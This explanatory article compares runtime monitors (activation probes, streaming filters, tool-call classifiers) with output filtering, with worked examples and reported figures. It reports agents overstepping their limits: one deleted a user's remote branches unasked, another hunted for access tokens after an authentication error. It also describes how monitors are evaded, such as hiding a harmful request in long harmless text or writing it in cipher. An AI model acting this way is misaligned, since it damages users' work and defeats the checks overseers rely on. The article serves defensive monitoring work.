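# Runtime monitoring for drift in AI systems, compared with output filtering

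## What do runtime monitors and output filters look at?

A runtime monitor measures a signal while an AI system is working and raises an alarm when the signal crosses a threshold. An output filter reads what the system has produced and blocks harmful material. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, points out that developers use both because they cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Problems can come from users, such as those who want help with a cyberattack, or from the system itself. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things a monitor may have to detect.

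### How a model writes and an agent acts

A large language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Software first converts the user's prompt into tokens, represented as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model then produces one new token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next. An application can turn the tokens back into text and display them as they arrive, which is why a chatbot's answer appears gradually.

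The model chooses each token by passing the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations carry much of the information the model has computed about the text, including information that never appears in its output, but people can't interpret the raw numbers by looking at them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates activations into sentences. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the activations represented the situation as a test but the model's text didn't mention one.

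An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, by a program that carries out the model's requests. After each query, the model either writes a final reply to the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. The model may make hundreds of tool calls before its final reply, so, as Bolin notes, the agent's output includes more than that reply. Often the main product is the code it has written or changed on the user's machine, and a filter that checks only the final reply misses most of what the agent did.

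### Where a check can sit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a search pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

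The earliest check is on the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors at Google DeepMind that examine only prompts, looking for requests to help with cyberattacks. An agent's input also includes web pages, tool results and stored memory, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes checks that cover these too, since an attacker can plant instructions in them. A prompt check can stop a bad request before the model answers, but it does not cover what the model does afterward, and a request to tidy up branches would not trigger it.

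A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model is generating (a later section explains how it computes its score). Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for the AI company Reflection AI that scores every token and raises an alert at the first token above the threshold. That alert can come during the model's reasoning, before a harmful tool call. Probes add little computation because the model has already produced the activations, and only the small classifier has to run. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, and gets only a number for whatever kind of harm the probe was trained to detect. A probe for cyberattacks would probably not react to the branch deletion, which involved no attacker.

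The written reasoning is easier to interpret, and a second language model can read the agent's plan before the agent acts. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, found that monitors that read the reasoning outperform those that read actions alone. It is uncertain how long this advantage will last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written and endorsed by researchers from several leading laboratories, warned that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed and that the method may be fragile. Newer evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to a greater ability to solve problems without writing out the steps. It also found that reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. AISI's *How AI systems are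 becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the institute's own pre-release tests of models. The obstacle in the branch case was simpler. The agent was overeager, so a monitor looking for hostile intent in its reasoning would probably have found none.

A streaming filter checks the response text as it is generated and can cut it off partway, but it has to judge an incomplete response and cannot take back words the user has already read. Holding the text in a buffer until it has been checked avoids the second problem but adds some delay. A filter that runs after generation can check the complete response. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) places its check for agents at this late point, covering both the draft reply and the record of the tool calls behind it, because a check after each of dozens or hundreds of calls would slow the agent noticeably. This would be too late to save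 the branches, since they would already have been deleted by the time the draft reply reported it.

The remaining place to look is between the model's request for a tool call and the call's execution. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes rules that intercept each proposed call and pass it, block it or send back a correction, with an alert to a human if the agent keeps failing. Anthropic's auto mode uses a language model as the classifier at this point, and the company says it would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, which might contain persuasive excuses, and the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. Because of this, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier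 cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

An ordinary text moderator is poorly suited to checking commands. *AgentTrust* (2026) argues that such a moderator's verdict on a disk-erasing command depends on the surrounding words and does not reflect that the command is irreversible. People may be no better. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine approval requests. They stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

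Checks on tool calls are hard to classify as either monitoring or filtering. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* classifies them as output checks, which is reasonable because the model produces the call. But the call is also an intermediate step in the task, and the check happens before the call can do harm.

### What counts as drift

Drift is a measurable shift in a system's inputs, internal states or behaviour away from a reference taken as normal. The definition can't be applied until someone specifies the reference, and that choice also determines the timescale over which drift is measured.

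To detect drift within a single response, a monitor can use the response's opening as the reference. For example, an answer may begin by explaining how a security flaw works and, some hundreds of tokens later, provide working attack code. A monitor that scores every token can detect a shift this fast. Alfano and colleagues show a harmful request in which the probe's score climbs from near zero to above the threshold within 19 tokens.

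Over a conversation or an agent's task, which may last minutes or hours, the natural baseline for measuring drift is the user's original request. Another incident from Anthropic's log shows this kind of drift. An agent hit an authentication error partway through its task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Programmers often search configuration files, but this search had moved far from the assignment.

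To detect drift over weeks of deployment, a monitor compares current activity with past traffic or with the previous version of the model. Users find new uses for the system, and developers update the model. After an update, a probe trained on the old version's activations receives activations that the new version computes differently. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog observes that some failures arise only under the full range of real-world use, which no pre-release test reproduces.

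Drift is different from out-of-distribution input, which is input unlike the data on which a model or monitor was trained or calibrated. A single message can be out-of-distribution without any change over time. Out-of-distribution input can also be harmless. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, including some ordinary user traffic that was unfamiliar to the probes but harmless. Drift can be harmless too. If a law firm's staff gradually switch from asking short questions to pasting in whole contracts, the firm's traffic drifts but nobody is worse off.

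Harm can occur without drift. A user may ask for malicious code in the first message and receive it in the first reply. The branch deletion is a subtler case, because listing, matching and deleting are all routine steps in tidying a project, and the agent took them to carry out the request. A drift alarm is therefore evidence that something has changed, but determining whether the change is related to harm requires separate evidence.

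### The neuron-pattern monitor and the measures of error

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an early monitor of internal states, designed to detect when an image classifier in an automated car is working outside its "comfort zone". The monitored neurons output either zero or a positive number, so each is either off or on. After training, the developers run the training images through the network again and record the on-off pattern in a layer close to the output for every image that the network classifies correctly. In operation, the monitor compares the pattern for a new image with the stored patterns for the class that the network has chosen, and raises a warning if the new pattern differs from all of them in more than a set number of neurons. In the paper's example, the network labels a scooter as a car, but the scooter's pattern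 matches none of the stored patterns for cars. Frequent warnings would also be a sign that the images on the road no longer resemble the training data, which is drift on the scale of weeks.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on images of handwritten digits. Scaled to 10,000 images, their percentages for a monitor that tolerates two differing neurons give these counts:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
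|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly classified | 19 | 100 | 119 |
| Correctly classified | 41 | 9,840 | 9,881 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that raise no alarm. If a wrong classification counts as harm, the miss rate is 100 out of 119, or 84%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, which is 41 out of 9,881, or 0.4%. Although this rate is low, false alarms outnumber correct ones by about two to one because errors are rare. Novelty and error are only loosely related, since the network read 41 digits correctly when its neurons formed unfamiliar patterns and misread 100 when the patterns were familiar.

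The threshold is the level at which a score triggers an alarm. In this monitor, it is the number of differing neurons allowed. Lowering that number to zero raised the number of warnings from 60 to 766. The miss rate fell to about 31%, and the false-alarm rate rose to about 7%. Every monitor with an adjustable threshold has this trade-off between misses and false alarms.

AUROC summarises a monitor's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC alone is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform at the threshold its operator chooses. The published percentages for the digits give an AUROC of about 0.82, but the same monitor misses 84% of the errors at the setting that raises the fewest alarms.

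Anthropic reports that auto mode's full check, at its working setting, mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff and let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. That 17% is only about nine actions.

### From neuron patterns to probes

Later monitors for image classifiers refined the same idea. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) covers monitors that store each neuron's lowest and highest value over the training data. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a variant that treats an input as abnormal when the number of neurons outside their bounds passes a threshold. Unfamiliarity is a reasonable warning sign in a classifier with a fixed list of road signs, but a much weaker one in a chatbot, which routinely receives unfamiliar requests.

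The first widely used checks on language models looked at text. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes Llama Guard (2023) and ShieldGemma (2024) as models that classify chat inputs and outputs against fixed lists of harms. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from 2023, lets developers program a sequence of checks around the model. *guardscope* (2026) lists execution checks among these, along with input and output moderation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that a system that uses tools needs checks on the arguments of its tool calls and on their downstream effects, which a classifier of chat text was not designed to judge.

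With probes, developers returned to monitoring internal states. Kramár and colleagues trace the simplest kind to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016, but large developers deployed them much later. By January 2026, Google was using them in Gemini to detect misuse. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new papers, compared that work with a similar system from Anthropic and noted that Google's probes read only the prompt, while Anthropic's read the whole exchange. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring, below a reviewing model and an investigating agent. To train a probe for misuse, developers have to collect labelled examples of the harm they want it to detect, whereas Cheng and colleagues built their 2018 monitor's store of patterns only from correct classifications.

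## When does acting earlier prevent harm that an output filter would not?

A probe needs access to a model's internals, and an output filter does not. The usual argument for going to the extra trouble is that an early alarm lets the operator stop harm before it happens. It has four premises:

1. The harm has a precursor, meaning a state or behaviour that comes before it and is rarer when no harm follows.
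2. A monitor can measure the precursor.
3. The measurement arrives early enough for a person or a program to act on it.
4. Acting at that point gives a better result than acting on the output.

A harmful passage always has causes earlier in the sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it. Evidence is needed to show whether those causes distinguish harmful passages from harmless ones. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that calls poaching illegal and then turns, with the word "However", to a step-by-step guide for people determined to do it. The "However" comes before the harm, but it also appears in many harmless answers. Models also usually pick each token at random from a weighted list. If a single pick decides between a warning and harmful instructions, a monitor twenty tokens earlier can at best estimate the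 probability of harm.

Whether a monitor can measure the precursor is a purely empirical question. The premise about timing depends on whether the lead time, which someone has to measure, is longer than the response time, which varies with who or what responds. The claim that acting early is better depends on what the output filter would have done instead, and it is the part of the argument most open to attack.

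### Holding the text back

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a filter on finished text works too late, because the user can read an unsafe token as soon as the model generates it. This is true only if the application streams unchecked text. If the application holds the text on its server until the filter approves it, the filter still prevents exposure.

Several products hold text back by default. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the documentation for a toolkit of content checks, recommends this for high-stakes uses and warns that the faster streaming mode may briefly show violating content. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a compromise in which Amazon's cloud service holds back one or more chunks of a response, scans them and then releases them. Microsoft (2023) introduced a filter that checks text without delaying the stream.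 At first, only approved customers could use it, because some harmful passages would get through that the default filter would have caught at once. Microsoft now offers that mode to all customers.

In an invented example, a model generates a 400-token response at 50 tokens a second, which takes 8 seconds. The first 120 tokens are harmless and the rest are harmful. Each check takes no time.

| Check | Harmful tokens the user sees | Wait for the first text |
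|---|---|---|
| Filter on the finished text, response streamed | 280 | None |
| Filter on the finished text, response held back | 0 | 8 seconds |
| Streaming filter every 50 tokens, response streamed | 30 | None |
| Streaming filter every 50 tokens, each chunk held back | 0 | 1 second |
| Runtime monitor that fires at token 100 | 0 | None |

The streaming filter finds nothing at tokens 50 and 100, then detects the harm at token 150, when 30 harmful tokens are already on the screen. If the application also holds back each chunk until the filter has checked it, the user waits one second for the first 50 tokens, gets the next 50 a second later and never sees the third chunk. The monitor prevents 280 tokens of exposure compared with the most common kind of filter, and saves the user one second compared with a streaming filter that holds back chunks. To save that second, it has to predict the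 harm correctly at token 100, before any harmful text appears.

Chunk sizes vary widely in practice. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* suggests chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and warns that 128-token chunks shorten the delay but can miss a violation that spans two chunks. With 200-token chunks, the user in the example would see 80 harmful tokens or wait 4 seconds. The default for agents in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is much shorter, at 50 characters, or roughly a dozen tokens of English. However, a smaller buffer may mean more calls to the filter, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails*.

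Checks also take time. If the streaming filter needs 0.3 seconds to check the text and output continues meanwhile, the user sees another 15 tokens. The monitor's alarm at token 100 comes 0.4 seconds before the harmful text starts, so a response that takes longer than that lets some of it through.

### Where earliness still matters

Some applications can't hold text back long enough to check it. In a spoken conversation even a one-second pause is noticeable, and many chatbots stream unchecked text because users dislike waiting. Removing the text later doesn't help if users have already read it. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was asked to list Chinese Nobel laureates. It displayed several names, but the whole text vanished when it began to write "Liu", for the dissident Liu Xiaobo. That filter targeted political speech, but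 users could also read dangerous instructions before a filter removed them.

An agent's tool calls can do irreversible damage, which a filter on its final reply would detect only afterwards. But holding each call until a classifier approves it is enough to prevent the damage, and that is a form of output filtering. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this approach. The Decoder reports that the agent tries another approach after a block, and that a person has to take over approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

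Holding back a tool call is less disruptive than holding back chat text, because nobody is waiting to read the call. The classifier uses a few extra tokens per call, which Anthropic has stopped charging for on several plans. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, compares this with human review, which becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours, and with skipping the checks, which lets through "the occasional deleted production resource". If a single call is plainly destructive, a check that blocks it already prevents the harm, so an alarm ten steps earlier adds little.

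An early alarm is more useful when harm builds up over many steps that look harmless. Suppose an agent copies customer records to a folder that its user doesn't realise is public. It makes 40 calls, each of which copies 500 records and looks like a routine backup. A check that detects the pattern at the 30th call can block that call and the rest, but 14,500 records are already exposed. A check that detects it at the fifth call limits the exposure to 2,000. The exposure depends on how soon the check detects the pattern, and either check could be an output filter if it reads the history of calls as well as the latest one. A filter that examines each call alone may never detect the pattern.

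Some output is harmful in ways its text doesn't reveal, such as working code with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. A filter can approve such code even if it reads the whole output before release. Disguised requests pose a similar problem for filters on prompts. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that tracks a model's activations as it writes. Without a defence, requests written in cipher drew harmful answers 29% of the time, averaged over four models. The monitor cut this to 14%. One text filter, Llama Guard 3, made no difference, and another, Qwen3Guard, cut it to 19%. The explanation given in *TrajGuard* is that the model has to decipher a request to answer it, so the meaning appears in its activations. However, both text filters read only the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well a filter on the answers would have done. Any advantage here also comes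 from reading activations rather than from acting earlier, since even an alarm at the last token would help if the application had held the response back.

Finally, whoever responds to an alarm may need time. A lead of 0.4 seconds is enough for a program to stop the model, but a person has to read the case and decide, which can take minutes. A chatbot's operator can pause the response during the review, as TrajGuard does briefly after an alarm. A moving car can't pause, so even if a filter withheld a bad steering command, the car would still need a good one. At 20 metres a second, it travels 40 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to take control.

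### What output filters do better

An output filter checks the output that would do the harm, whereas an alarm at token 100 is a prediction about output the model hasn't produced yet. That prediction can be wrong. A model may represent a poison in its activations while writing a safety leaflet, and the finished leaflet would show that it was harmless. If the operator stops the model at the alarm, nobody learns whether harm would have followed. To find out, the operator has to let the model continue in private, preferably several times, and count how many of the continuations turn harmful.

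Filters also work on any model whose text the operator can read, including models available only through a paid interface. TrajGuard needs the activations, so Liu and colleagues restrict it to models with downloadable weights. They also used 18,000 example instructions to establish what harmless and malicious activations look like, and they expect to recalibrate it for specialised fields such as medicine and law.

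A reviewer can also read a blocked passage and compare it with the rules, and a user who thinks the block was a mistake can point to the words in question. Neither can do this with only a probe's score, such as 0.93.

Monitors are still useful alongside output filters. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 abstract, reports that probes are roughly as accurate as text classifiers and that the two make uncorrelated errors, so each can catch some of what the other misses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends screening inputs, reasoning and outputs, through text or activations, for a similar reason.

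### Filters that read as the model writes

A streaming filter keeps most of these strengths and acts much sooner than a filter on finished text. But it is difficult to train, because it needs labels showing which tokens are unsafe, and most safety datasets only label a whole response as safe or unsafe.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one solution. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a language model with extra classifiers on its final layer, which label each new token of another model's response as safe, controversial or unsafe. To create its training labels, the team took responses already known to be unsafe or controversial and made a fragment ending at each token. Several language models then continued each fragment, and a full-text filter judged the results. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the fragment became a candidate for the point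 where the harm begins.

Such a label would have trained the filter to predict harm. The team deliberately removed most of this prediction, because language models can continue even a harmless fragment in a harmful way. A second model judged each candidate only on the words already present, with instructions not to predict what would follow. The first token to pass both tests became the boundary, and every token from there on received the unsafe or controversial label, so Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to recognise the start of harm.

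The filter raises a flag only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, which prevents stray alarms but delays the flag by one token. It scores about two points below the full-text version on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful cases caught). In about 86% of 813 responses where people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the first flag fell within that sentence. Reasoning text was harder for the filter, which detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 samples that included such text.

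A filter that reads each token once also takes less compute than repeatedly running a full-text filter. In the team's simulation, the full-text filter reread the whole response after every 32 new tokens. For a 400-token response, it would process 2,896 tokens, about seven times as many as the single-pass filter.

Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses with labels for individual words. A language model first marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, software then labelled content words, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful and left out function words, such as prepositions. FineHarm therefore marks harmful words throughout a response, including the first harmful word. The method is crude, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because harm often depends on more than the type of word.

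The streaming filter trained on FineHarm roughly matched full-text classifiers after reading, on average, the first 18% of a response. In the 400-token example, that would be 72 tokens, well before the harm begins at token 120. But the 18% figure doesn't measure how far ahead of the harm the filter acts. Harmful words in FineHarm are spread roughly evenly from start to finish, so the harm probably begins early in many of its responses, and a filter can stop those early without predicting harm.

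### The price of an early alarm

A monitor that fires sooner has to act on weaker evidence, because less of the response has been generated. Suppose a monitor's score in the 400-token example rises steadily from 0 at token 80 to 1 at token 140. A threshold of 0.8 triggers an alarm at token 128, after the harm has begun. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 moves the alarm to token 98, which is 22 tokens before the harm begins. The lower threshold also stops every harmless response whose score briefly reaches 0.3.

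Li and colleagues measured a version of this trade-off with a filter that stops a response once it has counted a set number of harmful tokens. As they raised that number, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. On their test set of roughly 1,280 harmful and 1,620 harmless responses, false alarms fell from about 240 to 24, while misses rose from about 13 to 115. A higher count also exposes the user to more harmful words before the filter acts. They suggest a low count for children's services and a higher one for customer support, where interruptions annoy people.

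Checking a response more often creates more chances to flag it wrongly, even when the threshold stays the same. In the same paper, running a classifier trained on complete responses after every token raised the share of harmless responses it flagged from about 7% to 37%, for the largest model tested. The paper's own filter of that size, trained on token labels, flagged about 2%.

An alarm that comes before the harm may be a good forecast or a mistake that happens to turn out right. Fang and colleagues asked people to mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses and compared it with the point where each filter fired. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the FineHarm filter often fired before anything unsafe had appeared. The Qwen Team's 86% is compatible with that finding, since a flag can fall in the right sentence and still come before the first unsafe word. Fang and colleagues, who were testing a rival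 filter of their own, attributed the early alarms to overreaction to keywords. But all 300 responses did turn harmful, so the early alarms were right about the outcome, and this sample can't show whether the filters predicted the harm or only reacted to keywords. The test would also need harmless responses that contain the same words.

An operator can reduce the disruption from false alarms by making the first action after an alarm mild. In TrajGuard, an alarm only pauses the response while the model that is writing it reads the prompt and the text so far and judges whether the text is harmful. If it judges the text harmless, the response continues. When Liu and colleagues removed this judging step and let the alarm stop the response, the false-alarm rate on harmless requests was 18.4 percentage points higher than for an undefended model, compared with 1.0 point higher for the full system.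 The full system added an average of 190 milliseconds per response. Running the judging step every 40 tokens, without a monitor to trigger it, gave the same false-alarm rate but added 750 milliseconds.

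## How does a monitor read a model's internal states?

Monitors usually read a language model's internal states with a probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Probes began as a research tool. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews work in which researchers trained them to find out which linguistic properties a network represents. A safety monitor uses the same method to detect a different property, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack.

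### Training a linear probe

*Undercurrent* (2026), which introduces software for running probes inside a live model, includes a small example of the whole process. The developers ran 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic according to crowd ratings, through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. At each of five layers, they recorded the activations for the last token and fitted a probe on 70% of the comments, using 15% to choose the best version and 15% for the test. The probes separated toxic from non-toxic comments with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85. The paper presents this as a demonstration, not a usable toxicity detector.

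The probe itself is a list of weights, w, with one weight for each activation, and a single number b, called the bias. If x is the list of activations for one token, the token's score is

s = w · x + b

To compute w · x, the software multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the products. The bias raises or lowers every score by the same amount. A function called the sigmoid, written σ, turns the score into a probability:

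p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2.5 gives 0.92 and a score of −1 gives 0.27.

Logistic regression is the standard way to find w and b. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The loss for an example is −ln p if y = 1 and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0, so a confident wrong answer has the largest loss. The software adjusts w and b until the average loss stops falling, and leaves the language model unchanged. It often adds a penalty for large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

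There is no set rule for which layer a monitor should read. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried several layers of an 80-layer model and chose layer 31. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the best results about three quarters of the way through its layers.

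Harmful examples can be scarce, especially examples of a model misbehaving on its own initiative. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, simulated this shortage with probes that detect spam. With only one to ten spam emails, training on those plus 1,750 ordinary emails gave an AUROC about 0.045 higher, on average, than training on equal numbers of each. Adding spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, possibly because they fit the style of the generated text. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so subtler misbehaviour may need more examples.

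### From token scores to an alarm

A monitor has to combine the token scores into one number to compare with a threshold. For example, suppose a toy model has only two activations per token, and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The first token has activations (0.2, 0.4), so its score is 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 − 1 = −1.0. The table shows the scores for a four-token text and two of the ways to combine them as the text arrives.

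| Token | Activations | Score | Moving average | Mean of the last two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.4) | −1.0 | −0.5 | n/a |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.3) | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.65 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.2) | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 4 | (1.8, 0.1) | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.15 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The mean of the first three scores is only 0.17, but the mean of all four is 0.75, so the alarm comes at the last token. Taking the maximum instead triggers the alarm one token earlier, at the score of 1.8. However, with the maximum, any single odd token can trigger an alarm.

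An exponential moving average reacts quickly but is less sensitive to single tokens. At each token, the monitor computes

m_t = α s_t + (1 − α) m_(t−1)

where s_t is the score of token t, m_t is the new average, m_(t−1) is the previous one and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the newest token counts. With α = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, the average reaches 0.7 at the third token and crosses the threshold there. A sliding-window mean, which averages only the most recent scores, crosses at the same token if the window is two tokens long.

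With attention weighting, the probe learns during training how much each token counts. It has a second list of weights, q, called the query. Token t's share of the total weight is exp(q · x_t) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The combined score is the average of the token scores, weighted by these shares. If q equals w, the four tokens get shares of about 2%, 4%, 31% and 63%, and the combined score is 2.1.

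The differences matter more in a long text. Put 96 harmless tokens, each scoring −1.0, in front of the same four:

| Method | Result for 4 tokens | Result for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | −0.93 |
| Maximum | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Moving average (highest value) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Mean of two scores (highest value) | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Attention weighting with q = w | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The mean now falls far below the threshold, so an attacker could hide a short harmful request in a long harmless document. The moving average still crosses at the same token, with a value of 0.575. Attention weighting fails in this example because each harmless token gets little weight, but 96 of them together get about 65%. A better query would reduce the problem. Kramár and colleagues instead apply attention within windows of ten tokens and take the highest result, a design they chose for Gemini's very long prompts.

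No single method works best in every experiment, because the evidence sits in different places for different tasks. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical advice. Attention weighting and the plain mean were among the best methods, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. Probes that used only the last token consistently performed poorly. Tillman and Mossing, however, got the best results from the last token when judging whether a film review was positive, probably because the model seems to combine information about the whole review there.

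Some newer probes replace the fixed rule with a small network that has a memory. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Reflection AI condenses 5,120 activations per token into 64 numbers, then uses them to update a running state of 128 numbers, so each score depends on the earlier messages as well as the current token. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, far fewer than the model it monitors has.

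The operator chooses the threshold separately, based on how much false alarms matter relative to missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on a validation set. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a missed attack two and a half times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless question about security.

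### Training with one label per conversation

Developers training a probe to score every token would ideally have a label for every token, but they often have only one label for a whole conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a problem and how Anthropic trained a probe despite it. A later section covers the system built around that probe.

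Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question about how door locks work. In one, the user goes on to plan a burglary, and the conversation is labeled "harmful". The other ends after the question and is labeled "harmless". If each token gets its conversation's label during training, the shared opening is labeled harmful once and harmless once. The loss is then lowest when the probe gives the opening a 0.5 probability of being harmful, although nothing in it is. A monitor with a threshold below 0.5 would stop the harmless conversation.

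One of Anthropic's remedies is to average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens before computing the loss. If one token scores 4.0 and the other fifteen score −1.0, the window mean is −0.69, so a single spike no longer makes the text look harmful. When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the window so that the software stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

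The other remedy is a weighted loss. Training multiplies the loss at token t by

exp(s_t / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ)

where s_t is the smoothed score at that token, the sum runs over all the tokens j in the conversation and τ is a setting called the temperature. With a small τ, almost all the weight falls on the highest-scoring tokens. With a large τ, every token counts about equally.

In the four-token example, with τ = 1 and no smoothing, the weights are the same 2%, 4%, 31% and 63% as before. If the label is "harmful", the low scores on the first two tokens add almost nothing to the loss, so training doesn't push up the scores for the harmless opening. If the label is "harmless", most of the weight falls on the last token, and its score of 2.5 is penalised heavily. That penalty suits a streaming monitor, since a single false alarm can cut off everything that follows. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues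 tested the two remedies on recorded attempts to get past Anthropic's safeguards. Each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most.

However, the probe's own scores determine which tokens count in this loss, and nothing checks that those tokens are the harmful ones. Alfano and colleagues avoided this problem by using finer labels. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each chunk after working through a series of policy questions. This produced about a million labelled chunks for training. The researchers then trained otherwise identical probes on chunk labels and on whole-conversation labels, and compared them using a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%. At the lowest of three training speeds, chunk labels raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.90.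 Whole-conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.96 against 0.95. An operator who wants to interrupt a conversation at the right moment therefore probably needs the finer labels, but one who only wants to review suspicious conversations afterwards may not.

### What a probe costs

Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations they read. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A linear probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes read a single layer, estimate that they use about a million times less computation than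 language-model monitors of similar accuracy. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best language model detected 55% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 43% for the best probe.

Counting operations understates the overhead of running a probe in a live service, because the software also has to move activations and wait for the scores. Alfano and colleagues measured this overhead with 64 simultaneous users, releasing each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared a graphics processor with the model, total output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but required five processors instead of four.

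In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with more expensive ways of reusing a model's computation. They trained every monitor on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The test set included about 2,500 prompts that outside testers had used to get harmful answers from Anthropic's models. For comparison, they also trained four separate classifiers, which added between 0.6% and 25% to the cost of running the main model.

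The alternative to a probe was a partly retrained model, which needed more compute. The researchers copied the model's last layer and trained the copy to complete a sentence with "harmful" or "not", while the original layer kept producing answers. The copy and the original shared all the earlier layers.

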